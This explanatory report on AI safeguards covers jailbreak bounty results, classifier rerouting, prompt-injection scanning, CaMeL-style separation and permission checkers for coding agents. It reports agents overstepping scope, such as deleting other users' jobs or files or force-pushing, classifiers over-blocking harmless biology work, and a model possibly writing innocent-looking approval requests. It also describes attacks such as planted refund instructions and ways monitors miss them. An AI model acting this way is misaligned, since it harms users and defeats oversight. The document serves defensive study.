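Red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, made about 198,000 attempts on the final version over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours. They took an average of 33 hours to find one in the two-stage cascade, less than in the exchange classifier. Because the campaigns differed in size, *Constitutional Classifiers++* uses the discovery rate per thousand queries as its main measure of robustness.

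The saving in computation is large, and the evidence for it is convincing. Anthropic puts the extra computation for the final system at roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. The evidence that this system is more secure than the cascade is much weaker because it depends on a single discovery. A standard 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand queries, which includes the rates of all three earlier versions. The researchers had also raised the maximum bounty to $35,000 and replaced four of the eight questions before testing the last two versions, so the campaigns were not quite comparable.

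Nobody in the bounty programme found an attack that extracted detailed answers to all eight questions from the final system. Nobody in the programme found one for the cascade either, but expert testers outside it found universal jailbreaks for the cascade using automated tools and considerable effort. The lack of a successful attack in a bounty programme is therefore only weak evidence that a system would withstand a well-equipped attacker.

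The refusal rate rose from 0.036% to 0.050% between the cascade and the final system. The 87% drop that Anthropic reports is relative to the 0.38% from the original 2025 study. Compared with the researchers' later implementation of the first version, the drop is about a third. The final rate counts every refused query, including any harmful ones, so the system wrongly refused at most 0.05% of all queries. The researchers measured this rate during December 2025 in a shadow deployment, in which a system scores real traffic without acting on it.

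### Rerouting requests in Claude Fable 5

The classifiers on Anthropic's 2026 models cover much more than weapons, and ordinary users notice them more. Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). At launch, Anthropic's apps sent flagged requests of every kind to Opus 4.8.

Under this arrangement, people with harmless questions still get an answer, and people with harmful ones get no more help than the weaker model would give. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5 with its classifiers on performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks. Because being blocked has such mild consequences for users, the company could choose to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls the "safety margin". According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the margin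 for cybersecurity was much larger than in any previous launch.

Amazon researchers soon found a way around the safeguards, prompting Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated how to exploit one. On June 12, after learning of their report, the US government applied export controls to the model. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. It argued that the bypass was minor because weaker models, including Opus 4.8, could find the same vulnerabilities. It nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, and access returned on July 1. The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

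#### How often users notice

At launch, Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. The outside tester Artificial Analysis recorded a switch to Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, according to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. The index is a collection of ten tests, so that figure is a poor guide to how often an ordinary user would see a switch.

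The figures of 5% of sessions and 0.05% of queries are not directly comparable because they use different units. If refusals were independent, a rate of 0.05% per query would affect 5% of sessions of about 100 queries each. The policies also differ, since the system tested on Sonnet 4.5 targeted dangerous weapons information, whereas Fable 5 launched with almost all biology blocked.

That breadth annoyed people. In *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Constantin (2026) described the over-blocking as a running joke and reported that harmless requests had set off the safeguards and that some sessions had stopped partway through a task. In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's constitution to describe permitted uses in more detail and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, this cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85%. Questions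 about symptoms or lab results now get through far more often, but work in virology, toxicology or molecular design still goes to the weaker model.

In *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic promised Claude Code users about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session than under Fable 5's previous safeguards. Part of this reduction came from a policy change that allows Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities but not to develop ways to exploit them. Neither percentage is enough to calculate the new share of affected sessions, because the calculation also requires knowing how the original 5% was divided among biology, cybersecurity and everything else.

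Anthropic also restricts some work on building advanced language models. Fortune (2026) reported that the company did this covertly when it launched Fable 5, then abandoned that policy after a backlash from researchers and developers. Under the current rules, which also cover Fable 5.2, a narrow set of these tasks triggers a visible switch to another model. Hiding the restriction would have made it harder to probe, but users could not have told a deliberate restriction from a bad answer.

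#### What a switch does to a long job

In the apps, the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. Switching back may set off the classifier again, because the flagged request is still in the conversation. Someone who leaves an agent running overnight could therefore find that a weaker model did most of the work. Users can turn off automatic switching so that a flagged request pauses the conversation instead.

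Developers who use Anthropic's programming interface have to set up the switch themselves. Without it, a request that would continue on Opus in an app ends in a refusal. Both outcomes appear in Anthropic's own benchmark results. On most of the tests, an Opus model completed the tasks that the safeguards had interrupted, but on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, the interrupted tasks scored zero.

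Users may also have to pay for a blocked request. Anthropic charges for refusals that arrive before any output if they come from the biology, distillation or language-model development classifiers. It does this to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards, and it says its false-alarm rates are lowest in these categories. Users can still be charged when a harmless question is blocked by mistake.

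Less powerful models now have similar classifiers too. Anthropic lists Opus 5, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 among the models whose classifiers can decline a request. All these classifiers have difficulty when a user spreads a harmful project over many requests that each look acceptable.

### One check just before the reply

An agent may make dozens of tool calls between the request and the answer, and a check on only those two texts would miss them. In *AgentDoG 1.5*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory propose a single check of the whole run just before the reply is sent. They trained a family of small guardrail models on about 1,000 examples. Software between the agent and the user records the request, the tool calls, their results and any available reasoning. When the agent has drafted its reply, the software holds it while the guardrail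 examines the full record, then sends it if the verdict is "safe" and blocks it otherwise.

The first argument for this position is speed, since a check after every tool call would add a delay each time. The second is context, since reading a customer's file and sending an email may each be fine, but a check that examines each step alone could miss that the email contains the file. Checking before the reply is also practical because the common agent frameworks allow it, although frameworks differ in where they let developers insert checks.

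The researchers tested the idea on OpenClaw, an open agent system, using three collections of unsafe cases. The table shows how many unsafe replies still reached the user.

| Test | Cases | No guardrail | Qwen3Guard, 4B | Llama Guard 3, 8B | AgentDoG, 0.8B | AgentDoG, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawSafety | 16 | 9 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| AgentHazard | 260 | 109 | 109 | 109 | 76 | 70 |
| CIK-Bench | 35 | 33 | 32 | 14 | 30 | 15 |

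(B stands for billions of parameters, a measure of a model's size.)

The AgentHazard result is the most informative because it has the most cases and the two conventional classifiers stopped none of the unsafe replies. Those replies leak hidden instructions or descriptions of the agent's tools, which classifiers built to find harmful content may not recognise as a problem. The larger AgentDoG model did better but still let through 70 of the 109 unsafe replies. On CIK-Bench, Llama Guard did about as well as the larger AgentDoG and much better than the smaller one. The comparison measured unsafe replies and delay but not how many good replies each guardrail would have blocked, so a guardrail that blocked everything would have scored perfectly on safety.

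AgentDoG produces its first token in under a third of a second on average, but its full output includes an analysis of several hundred tokens. At the measured speeds, a complete output takes about 5 seconds from the smaller model and between 8 and 11 from the larger one. Running the larger model after each of 40 tool calls would add more than five minutes, which is a good reason to run such a slow, thorough check only once. Llama Guard needs only about a tenth of a second per check, so 40 of its checks would take roughly as long as one from the smaller AgentDoG. Speed therefore doesn't rule out fast checks during the workflow.

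A check before the reply is seriously limited because it runs after everything else the agent has done. If the shop's agent refunds $180 for a $40 teapot, the check may detect the mistake in the record, but the refund has already gone through. Blocking the reply could then make matters worse, because the customer would receive the money without an explanation and might write in again.

The tests largely avoid this problem. The main evaluation includes only cases in which blocking the final reply can still prevent the harm, and the researchers kept just 35 cases from CIK-Bench because many of the original attacks cause harm earlier. In the ClawSafety cases, however, a reply counts as unsafe if it indicates that the agent has completed a harmful financial action, so blocking the message counts as a success even if the agent has already moved the money. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their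 guardrail can't fully prevent harm from earlier side effects. They recommend combining it with checks on selected tool calls, permission rules and human approval for high-risk actions.

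## Checks on what the agent reads while it works

A check on the customer's complaint runs once, before the agent starts work. In the shop's case it finds nothing wrong, because the complaint is honest. The teapot broke, and the customer wants $40 back. The problem is in the courier's email, where someone has added a line directing refunds to a different account. The agent opens that email a few steps later, after the check has finished.

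Even if a developer made the input check read attachments too, it would not cover the courier's tracking page, which the sub-agent fetches during the job and which may change from hour to hour. The harness has to check each web page, file and reply from an outside tool as it arrives to catch any instructions planted in it.

### Scanning a tool result

The scan happens between two steps of the agent loop, after the harness fetches the email the agent asked for and before it adds the text to the prompt. The scanner is usually a classifier trained to recognise text meant to redirect an agent. If it finds none, the harness passes the email on unchanged. Otherwise, the harness can add a warning, remove the suspicious passage or block the whole email.

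Claude Code's scan covers files, web pages, command output and responses from outside tools, and it issues a warning if it finds a problem. Anthropic treats sub-agents' findings similarly. A sub-agent with a legitimate task may read a hostile page halfway through, so when it finishes, a classifier reviews everything it did. If the classifier finds a problem, the harness puts a warning in front of the findings but still hands them over.

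These scans address only prompt injection, not fraud by the customer or the agent's own mistakes.

### Warning or blocking

Blocking gives the most protection against a real attack, but it also does the most damage when the alarm is false. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on 60 tasks in shopping, code hosting and everyday errands. Every task included at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page asking the user to log in first. An undefended agent running on GPT-4o completed 53% of the tasks. It completed 10% with the PIGuard detector and none with ProtectAI's, because neither detector could reliably tell helpful instructions from hostile ones.

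A third detector, Meta's PromptGuard 2, caused no such trouble when there were no attacks. Under attack, however, the agent completed only 21% of its tasks with the detector, compared with 56% with no defence. Whenever the detector flagged a tool result, the harness discarded the whole result, including the information the agent needed. Even so, 27% of attacks succeeded, compared with 38% with no defence.

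False alarms add up over a long document just as they do over a long run. If a scanner reads a 50-page contract one page at a time and wrongly flags 1% of harmless pages, it has about a 40% chance of flagging at least one page, assuming independent errors. A harness that blocks flagged documents would withhold the whole contract from the agent. Stripping removes only the flagged page, but the agent may have no indication that its summary leaves out a clause. A warning keeps all the text available, so a false alarm does little more than make the agent unnecessarily cautious.

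However, a warning works only if the model follows it. *AgentDyn* also tested spotlighting, which marks all untrusted text as untrusted without trying to detect attacks. Task completion hardly changed. Attack success fell by about a quarter on GPT-4o (from 38% to 28%) and by two-thirds on Claude Sonnet 3.5 (from 12% to 4%).

Anthropic has measured how much its own scan adds to its models' resistance to attacks. For the Claude Opus 5 system card, a safety report released with the model in July 2026, Anthropic gave an automated attacker 200 attempts at each scenario. The table shows results for models using extended thinking, in coding and in computer use, where the agent operates a screen.

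| Setting and model | Successful attempts, no scan | Successful attempts, with scan | Scenarios broken at least once, no scan | Scenarios broken at least once, with scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 2.09% | 23 of 40 | 15 of 40 |
| Coding, Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.18% | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Coding, Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.41% | 8 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Computer use, Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 5.11% | 7 of 14 | 8 of 14 |
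| Computer use, Opus 5 | 0.54% | 0.25% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |

The scan cut successful coding attacks on both Opus models by about 70%, but it cut successful computer-use attacks on Opus 4.8 by only 28% and made little difference to Mythos 5. Switching from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 reduced successful attacks more than adding the scan to Opus 4.8. Even with the scan, a persistent attacker got through to Opus 4.8 at least once in 15 of the 40 coding scenarios. Anthropic points out that real attackers seldom get 200 attempts at a scenario they can study in advance.

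Scans can improve quickly. When Anthropic released Opus 4.5, the original safeguards in its Chrome extension had reduced the success rate of attacks on that model only from 8.0% to 7.6%. Improved safeguards reduced it to 1.4%. The company had changed both the classifiers and how the system guides the model after a detection, so the figures don't show which change mattered more.

Attacks that adapt to a detector succeed much more often than fixed ones. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found that PIGuard stopped every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini but let 28% of adapted ones succeed. The success rate of adapted attacks against PIGuard also depended on the wording of the user's request. It was 54% when the request left the choice of action to outside material, as in "do all the tasks on my to-do list", and 17% when the request specified the action and its details. A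 shop can therefore lower its risk, whatever scanner it uses, by telling the agent exactly what to look for in a courier's email.

### Passing fields instead of text

A developer can also limit what outside material can contribute, so that safety doesn't depend on recognising an attack. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* recommends passing only structured fields from one step of a workflow to the next, such as a choice from a fixed list. The shop could have a separate model read the courier's email and return a delivery date and a yes or no for whether the courier recorded damage. The agent that handles refunds would receive only those two values, so the line about a different account could not reach it.

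OpenAI also advises developers to keep untrusted text out of developer messages, the standing instructions that a model ranks above the user's. It says these measures greatly reduce the risk but don't remove it. Fields can still contain false values. If the form had a field for the refund account, an attacker could enter a false one, and if it had a field for free-form comments, an attacker could write a whole instruction there.

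*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) describes an earlier system that applies the idea to web pages. The system replaces the untrusted parts of a page with labelled placeholders before the agent sees it. The agent can ask about the hidden parts, but only through another model whose answers must be yes or no, a number, a date or a choice from a list. The paper's own design also checks these answers against trusted evidence before accepting them. The shop could likewise compare the email's delivery date with the courier's official record.

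### CaMeL

Fixed fields suit a workflow the developer has planned in advance. A general assistant must plan each request separately, so it needs a way to use outside material without letting that material choose its actions. Simon Willison (2023) proposed a way to do this in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. One model receives only trusted instructions and chooses the actions. A second model reads untrusted material but has no tools, so an attacker who manipulates it does not directly gain control of anything.

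Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) turned this pattern into a working system. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains its parts. A planning model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python before it sees any outside material. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. When the program needs information from an untrusted source, the interpreter passes the text to a reading model, which returns a value such as a name or a date.

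For the broken teapot, the plan might be:

1. Look up the customer's order and find the price of the teapot.
2. Have the reading model determine from the email whether the courier recorded any damage.
3. If it did, refund that price to the account in the order record.
4. If it did not, send the case to a member of staff.

The planted line about a different account may confuse the reading model, but that model can only answer the question in step 2. The planning model never reads the email, and the interpreter takes the account from the order record, as the plan requires. Outside material can affect which of the planned branches the program follows but can't add a new action, a property security researchers call control-flow integrity.

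Even when an agent's actions are fixed, an attacker can tamper with the data they use. *CaMeLoT* gives the example of a plan that reads a chat channel, extracts a colleague's email address and sends a message to it. An attacker who gets a false address into the channel could divert the message without changing the plan. CaMeL therefore labels every value with its source and the people allowed to read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these labels against its policies. A policy against untrusted recipients would stop the message even if the address were correct, so strict policies can prevent useful work.

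### What CaMeL costs in usefulness

In the original results, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, according to *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026). The losses were much larger in later tests. When *SecureClaw* (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo, none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw's own design, which keeps the usual step-by-step agent loop, completed 59 of them but let some attacks succeed. Of the ten defences that Ma and colleagues compared, CaMeL was the most effective overall, but it reduced task completion the most on four of the five models.

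On AgentDyn, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed no tasks. That result depends heavily on the choice of tasks. Every AgentDyn task requires the agent to change its plan in response to what it finds, whereas Li and colleagues count only six such tasks among AgentDojo's 97. Most real workloads probably fall between the two.

*SecureClaw* got a very different result from the original on the same benchmark, so the choice of tasks can't explain the difference. It used an adapted version of the released software, and CaMeL's results depend heavily on its settings. In the reruns reported by *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL blocked every attack with its policies on, but its usefulness collapsed, while some attacks succeeded with the policies off. The same paper reports near-perfect security with no loss of usefulness for its own system, RANDORI, which would be a large advance if it holds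 up on open-ended tasks.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 112 industrial maintenance tasks and examined why tasks failed. CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. Most failures occurred because the planning model had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. If the order record lists two teapots, an ordinary agent can ask the customer which one broke, but CaMeL can do so only if the plan already includes that question. The planning model also has to know the format of each tool's output in advance, so the researchers had to add it to every tool description.

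Planning ahead can introduce new mistakes. In some runs, a sub-agent could not find data for the requested machine or period and returned data for a similar one. The main agent had already written its program, so it used the wrong data and did not detect the substitution. In the shop, an agent whose design stops a forged email could still refund the wrong order.

Stronger models lose less, with an average drop of 13.4 points for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Computer use is harder because the planning model has to anticipate what may appear on a screen it can't see. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to this setting and kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models. The plans averaged 213 lines, compared with 52 for AgentDojo, and about half the planned steps were fallbacks that a given run never used.

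### Keeping the separation between agents

CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent delegates to another. Suppose the shop's main agent obtains a summary of the tracking page and includes it in the instruction for a second sub-agent that sends messages. The main agent's planning model never receives the summary, but the sub-agent's planning model receives it as part of a user's request and treats it as trusted. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering" and prove that it is possible in almost any hierarchy of such agents that reads untrusted material. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and outside data through separate channels, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that contains tool output.

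They tested both versions on AgentDojo tasks divided among several agents. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately and never with multi-CaMeL. On the maintenance tasks, multi-CaMeL lowered the success rate by a further 3.2 points on average. That is a small loss for closing a known gap, but mainly older models benefited. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro accounted for nearly all the successful attacks, while GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL. The researchers caution that stronger attacks might still succeed against GPT-5.5.

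*CaMeLoT* addresses a different weakness. CaMeL applies its policies only when a tool call is about to run, so a long job may fail at its last step because the plan never included a required approval. *CaMeLoT* converts the plan into a model of every path it could take and checks these paths before anything runs. If a path breaks a rule, the planning model receives a description of that path and tries to repair the plan. With such a rule, the shop could reject any plan that pays a refund before looking up the order.

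None of these additions can ensure that what an email says is true. A forged damage report from a courier could still send the program down the refund branch, and Foerster and colleagues show that this kind of deception remains possible in computer use. Separation also fails if the user asks the agent to follow whatever instructions a document contains, because the document's author then chooses the agent's actions. *The LLMbda Calculus* found that four independently built systems had trouble with cases of this general kind and argues that these cases mark a limit of the whole approach.

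### The Trajectory Labs evaluation

Separation helps most when the model is easy to redirect, and some recent models are not. Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to compare Claude Code with OpenAI's Codex, using the versions available on July 17, 2026. The company ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. In real use, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as financial fraud or the theft of private data. Anthropic had not seen the scenarios beforehand.

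| Product and model | Attacks that succeeded with automatic checks | Attacks that succeeded without them |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | 0% for each model | 0.09% on average |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% | 19.03% |

The automatic checks are auto mode's scan and permission checker for Claude Code, and a feature called Auto-review for Codex.

Almost all of Claude Code's protection in this test came from the models. If the 0.09% average covers the same three models, it represents about two successes in 2,160 attempts, which left auto mode almost nothing to stop. Auto-review cut successful attacks on Codex by 69%, from about 137 to 42. The test is therefore better evidence that Auto-review works than that auto mode does, even though attacks still succeeded more often on Codex with Auto-review than on Claude Code without auto mode.

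The comparison between products has other limits. The testers had developed the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, so the attacks weren't designed for any of the models compared. Trajectory Labs connected both products to the same browser tools and left out the safeguards in each company's own browser extension. Anthropic itself says the results should be read as measuring the underlying model, not every safeguard a product might have. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

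The zero also comes from a small set of scenarios. Ten runs of the same scenario are unlikely to be independent, and 72 scenarios have about an even chance of missing a weakness present in 1% of similar ones. Willison (2026) reports in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that, within weeks of Anthropic's announcement, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on auto mode that he said worked 80% of the time.

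Anthropic's own browser tests show more clearly what auto mode can add. In 129 scenarios with ten attempts each, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded 31.5% of the time without safeguards and 0.08% with auto mode. For Mythos 5 the rate fell from 29.7% to zero, and for Sonnet 5 from 0.93% to zero. Anthropic did not test the scan and the permission checker separately here, so it is unknown how much each contributed. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded far more often on Mythos 5 than on Sonnet 5, so a developer can't assume that a more powerful model will be harder to redirect, and should test the chosen model before deciding how much to rely on it.

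## Checks on each action before it runs

A permission checker, which approves or refuses an agent's actions in the user's place, is the last automatic check before an action takes effect. It can therefore stop overeager actions and honest mistakes, which often can't be detected in the user's request or the material the agent reads. To judge an action correctly, the checker needs information about what the action will do and whether the user has authorised it. Checkers in current products often lack one of these, and they have much higher error rates on tests that depend on the missing information than on their developers' own tests.

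### One action through Claude Code's auto mode

A user told Claude Code to "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a shared computing cluster. The agent queried the cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to someone else. Anthropic gives this case, adapted from its incident log, as an example of what auto mode should block.

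Claude Code first compares a proposed action with its allow rules. Built-in rules allow tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files. Users can add rules, for example to allow a code formatter, but auto mode sets aside any rule broad enough to allow almost anything, because it would let the most dangerous commands skip the checker. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 5% of active command-line users had a rule allowing every shell command. Another 43% had a rule allowing any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive.

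Edits to files inside the project folder also go ahead without a check. This keeps routine coding fast, and users can review the edits later through version control. The checker receives everything else, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools and changes to files elsewhere on the computer. The command to delete the job is in this group.

The checker is a language model. It was Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic described the design in March 2026, and the default is now Sonnet 5. It first answers yes or no in a single token, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it flags the action, it receives the same text again with an instruction to reason carefully before deciding. Because the two prompts are almost identical, the second stage can reuse most of the computation from the first.

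The prompt requires the checker to judge an action's real effect, not just its wording. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the checker has to evaluate what the script does. It compares the action with more than 20 block rules, looks for exceptions and then considers what the user authorised. The rules cover irreversible deletion, data leaks, weakened security and interference with other people's work. Anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In the earlier deletion example, the user never named a job, so the checker should block the action.

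Companies can adapt the rules and list the systems they trust. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the checker by default trusts the working folder and the remote repositories connected to it when the session began. An agent therefore can't make a new destination trusted by connecting it mid-session. The checker also ignores custom rules stored in the project folder. Anthropic's reason is that a downloaded project could otherwise bring its own permissions.

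If the checker blocks the deletion, the agent receives the reason and could ask the user which job to cancel. After repeated denials, the decision goes back to a person. If the checker returns no verdict, Claude Code denies the action. A few actions stay blocked even if the user asks for them. For example, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand to send code or secrets to an outside destination.

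Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced auto mode as a research preview on one subscription plan. It is now the default for new terminal sessions on every plan, so its errors affect many people who never chose it.

### What the checker can't see

Claude Code shows the checker the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but removes the agent's own prose and the results of its tools. If the checker read the agent's prose, the agent could persuade it to approve a bad action, for example by claiming to have created the job it wanted to delete. Because the checker never reads tool results, it also can't follow instructions planted in them. The separate scan is meant to catch those instructions.

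Anthropic also tested giving the checker more or less to read. When it could also read the agent's messages and the tool results, it caught fewer overeager actions, perhaps because a longer record is harder to read and the agent's own account influences the checker more. When it could read only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but also blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

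The chosen design withholds useful evidence from the checker. In the job example, the checker receives a command to delete a numbered job, but not the query result that might show who owns it. It also can't determine whether the agent found the number or made it up. A shop using the same design would have a similar problem with refunds, because its checker would receive a complaint about a broken teapot and a proposed refund of $180, but not the order record showing that the teapot cost $40.

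Anthropic has since filled some of these gaps. The checker now receives the repository's current status before the agent runs a command that could discard unsaved work. It also receives information on whether a destination is public, private or trusted before the agent uploads code there. Claude Code supplies these facts directly, so the checker still doesn't have to read what the agent has read.

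### Auto-review and the sandbox boundary

OpenAI's checker for Codex reviews far fewer actions. Codex works inside a sandbox, and anything the sandbox allows runs without review. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the checker reviews the agent's requests to go outside the sandbox, for instance to reach a blocked website or edit a file outside the permitted folders. It also reviews calls to outside tools that require approval.

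| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions checked | All except allowed tools and edits inside the project | Requests that would otherwise need a person's approval, mostly to leave the sandbox |
| What the checker reads | User messages and tool calls | User messages, tool calls, tool results and the agent's visible messages |
| When it stops the agent | 3 denials in a row, or 20 in a session | 3 denials in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews, within one turn |

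Neither checker reads the agent's hidden reasoning. Auto-review can run read-only commands to look up missing information, though it rarely does. In the shop, it could read the order record and detect that $180 is too much. It could also read the courier's email, including any instructions planted there.

The user can overrule a denial, but only for one retry of that exact action. The retry goes through Auto-review again, and the checker may still deny it if company policy does not let users override that kind of denial.

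Auto-review relies on the sandbox to keep unreviewed actions harmless, but the sandbox can't always do that. For example, an agent can delete a week's work from a folder it is allowed to edit without asking for permission. OpenAI also warns that a model hiding its intentions could do harm inside the sandbox or write an approval request that looks innocent.

### The developers' own measurements

In March 2026, Anthropic tested the checker on three sets of actions. The first was 10,000 ordinary calls from its own employees' work. The second was 52 overeager actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The third was 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, many of which Anthropic had disguised.

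| Test | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary calls | False blocks | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 17% figure covers the most realistic dangers, but it represents only about nine misses out of 52 actions, which gives a 95% interval of about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but had also found something that looked like permission. For example, it treated one user's request to "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission for a force-push, which overwrites a repository's history. Anthropic tried rewording the prompt to prevent such mistakes but found no version that helped more than it hurt.

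*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures from April 2026. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside the company, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 went to Auto-review, which approved 713 and denied seven. The agent found a safer route after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted people 720 times.

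Auto-review also approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved themselves. Some of the denials may have been right, since people sometimes approve things they shouldn't, so the false-block rate may be lower than 0.9%.

The researchers tested Auto-review's ability to catch dangerous actions mostly on synthetic cases. It denied 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt-injection cases involving remote code execution, stolen secrets or uploads to outside services. The prompt-injection figure fell to 90.2% when the test also included destructive deletions and tampering with data. Trębacz and colleagues say the extra misses were mostly cases the checker rated too minor to block, and that researchers often agreed with the rating. On a third test, MonitoringBench, Auto-review caught 96.1% of cases, but a case counted as caught if the checker would have rejected any action in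 the run.

These figures don't show which product is safer, because the companies tested on different kinds of cases. Auto-review missed 9.7% of overeager actions in OpenAI's synthetic cases, and auto mode missed 17% in Anthropic's real ones. Both companies also measured false blocks on their own employees' work, which a checker may recognise as acceptable more easily than the work of an unfamiliar company.

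Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, gave auto mode a harder test by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions over two weeks. It shared the successful attacks with Anthropic, which then strengthened the checker, mainly by giving it the extra facts about repositories and new rules for handling data. Apollo retested the checker on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

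Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. That figure includes the attacks Anthropic had used to improve the checker, so the result on unseen attacks is better evidence of improvement. The announcement doesn't give a false-block rate for the new version, so the new version might also block more legitimate work.

### When the request is ambiguous

Independent researchers have found much higher miss rates when users leave the limits of a task unstated. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on AmPermBench, their set of 128 deliberately ambiguous requests involving cancelling jobs, restarting services, cleaning up files and deleting code branches. Each request has a clear goal but leaves open which objects the agent may touch, how far the effects may spread or how much risk is acceptable.

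The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81% of those that went beyond what the user wanted. Some got through because the checker never received edits inside the project folder, which made up 93 of the 253 actions. When the usual command for cleaning up files was unavailable, for example, the agent often edited the records directly, and auto mode missed 92.9% of the out-of-scope actions in that group. Among the 160 actions it did receive, the checker still missed 70.3% of the out-of-scope ones and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones.

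In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) later ran the same 128 tasks on Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. They set up Codex so that its checker also reviewed commands inside the sandbox. Each task had a reference answer listing the objects the agent was allowed to change, and any action on another object counted as out of scope.

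During these runs, Claude Code's checker approved 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions (54%) and blocked 37% of authorised ones. Qwen Code's approved 28 of 35 out-of-scope actions (80%) and blocked 31% of authorised ones, and Codex's approved 78 of 84 (93%) and blocked 10%. The Codex and Qwen Code checkers blocked a slightly larger share of authorised actions than of out-of-scope ones. For all three products, the difference between the two block rates was small enough to be due to chance.

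The results can't show which checker is best, because each one judged only its own agent's proposals, and Claude Code's agent proposed far fewer out-of-scope actions than Codex's. Claude Code's checker was also inconsistent. When the researchers submitted the same 24 actions twice more, it missed 10 the first time and 16 the second.

#### Deleting another person's files

In one task, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of ticket numbers, without saying whose files it may delete. The agent finds files in that range that belong to another user and proposes deleting them. The checker approves because the files fit the description and the user asked for a deletion.

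According to the reference answer, the agent may delete only the requesting user's files. When the researchers add this restriction to the request, the checker blocks the same command. In this kind of task, the restriction might let the agent delete only files in the development environment that belong to a user called Alex and to the login component.

The checker would have needed the user's instructions as well as the names of the files' owners. Some users want an agent to clear out everybody's old experiments, so a colleague's name on a file counts against deletion only if the user has limited the task to their own files.

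#### Why the miss rates are so much higher

Across the three products, 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. The checkers had no access to these rules, and an authorised deletion could look exactly like a forbidden one, so they did poorly at telling the two apart.

Anthropic's 52 overeager actions differed from those in AmPermBench because an employee had refused each one or someone had flagged it later. Many were probably recognisable as dangerous from the command alone. AmPermBench was designed to be ambiguous and consists largely of ordinary commands that may act on the wrong object. A company whose staff give precise instructions should expect fewer misses than the benchmark suggests, and one whose staff type "clean this up" should expect a miss rate above 17%.

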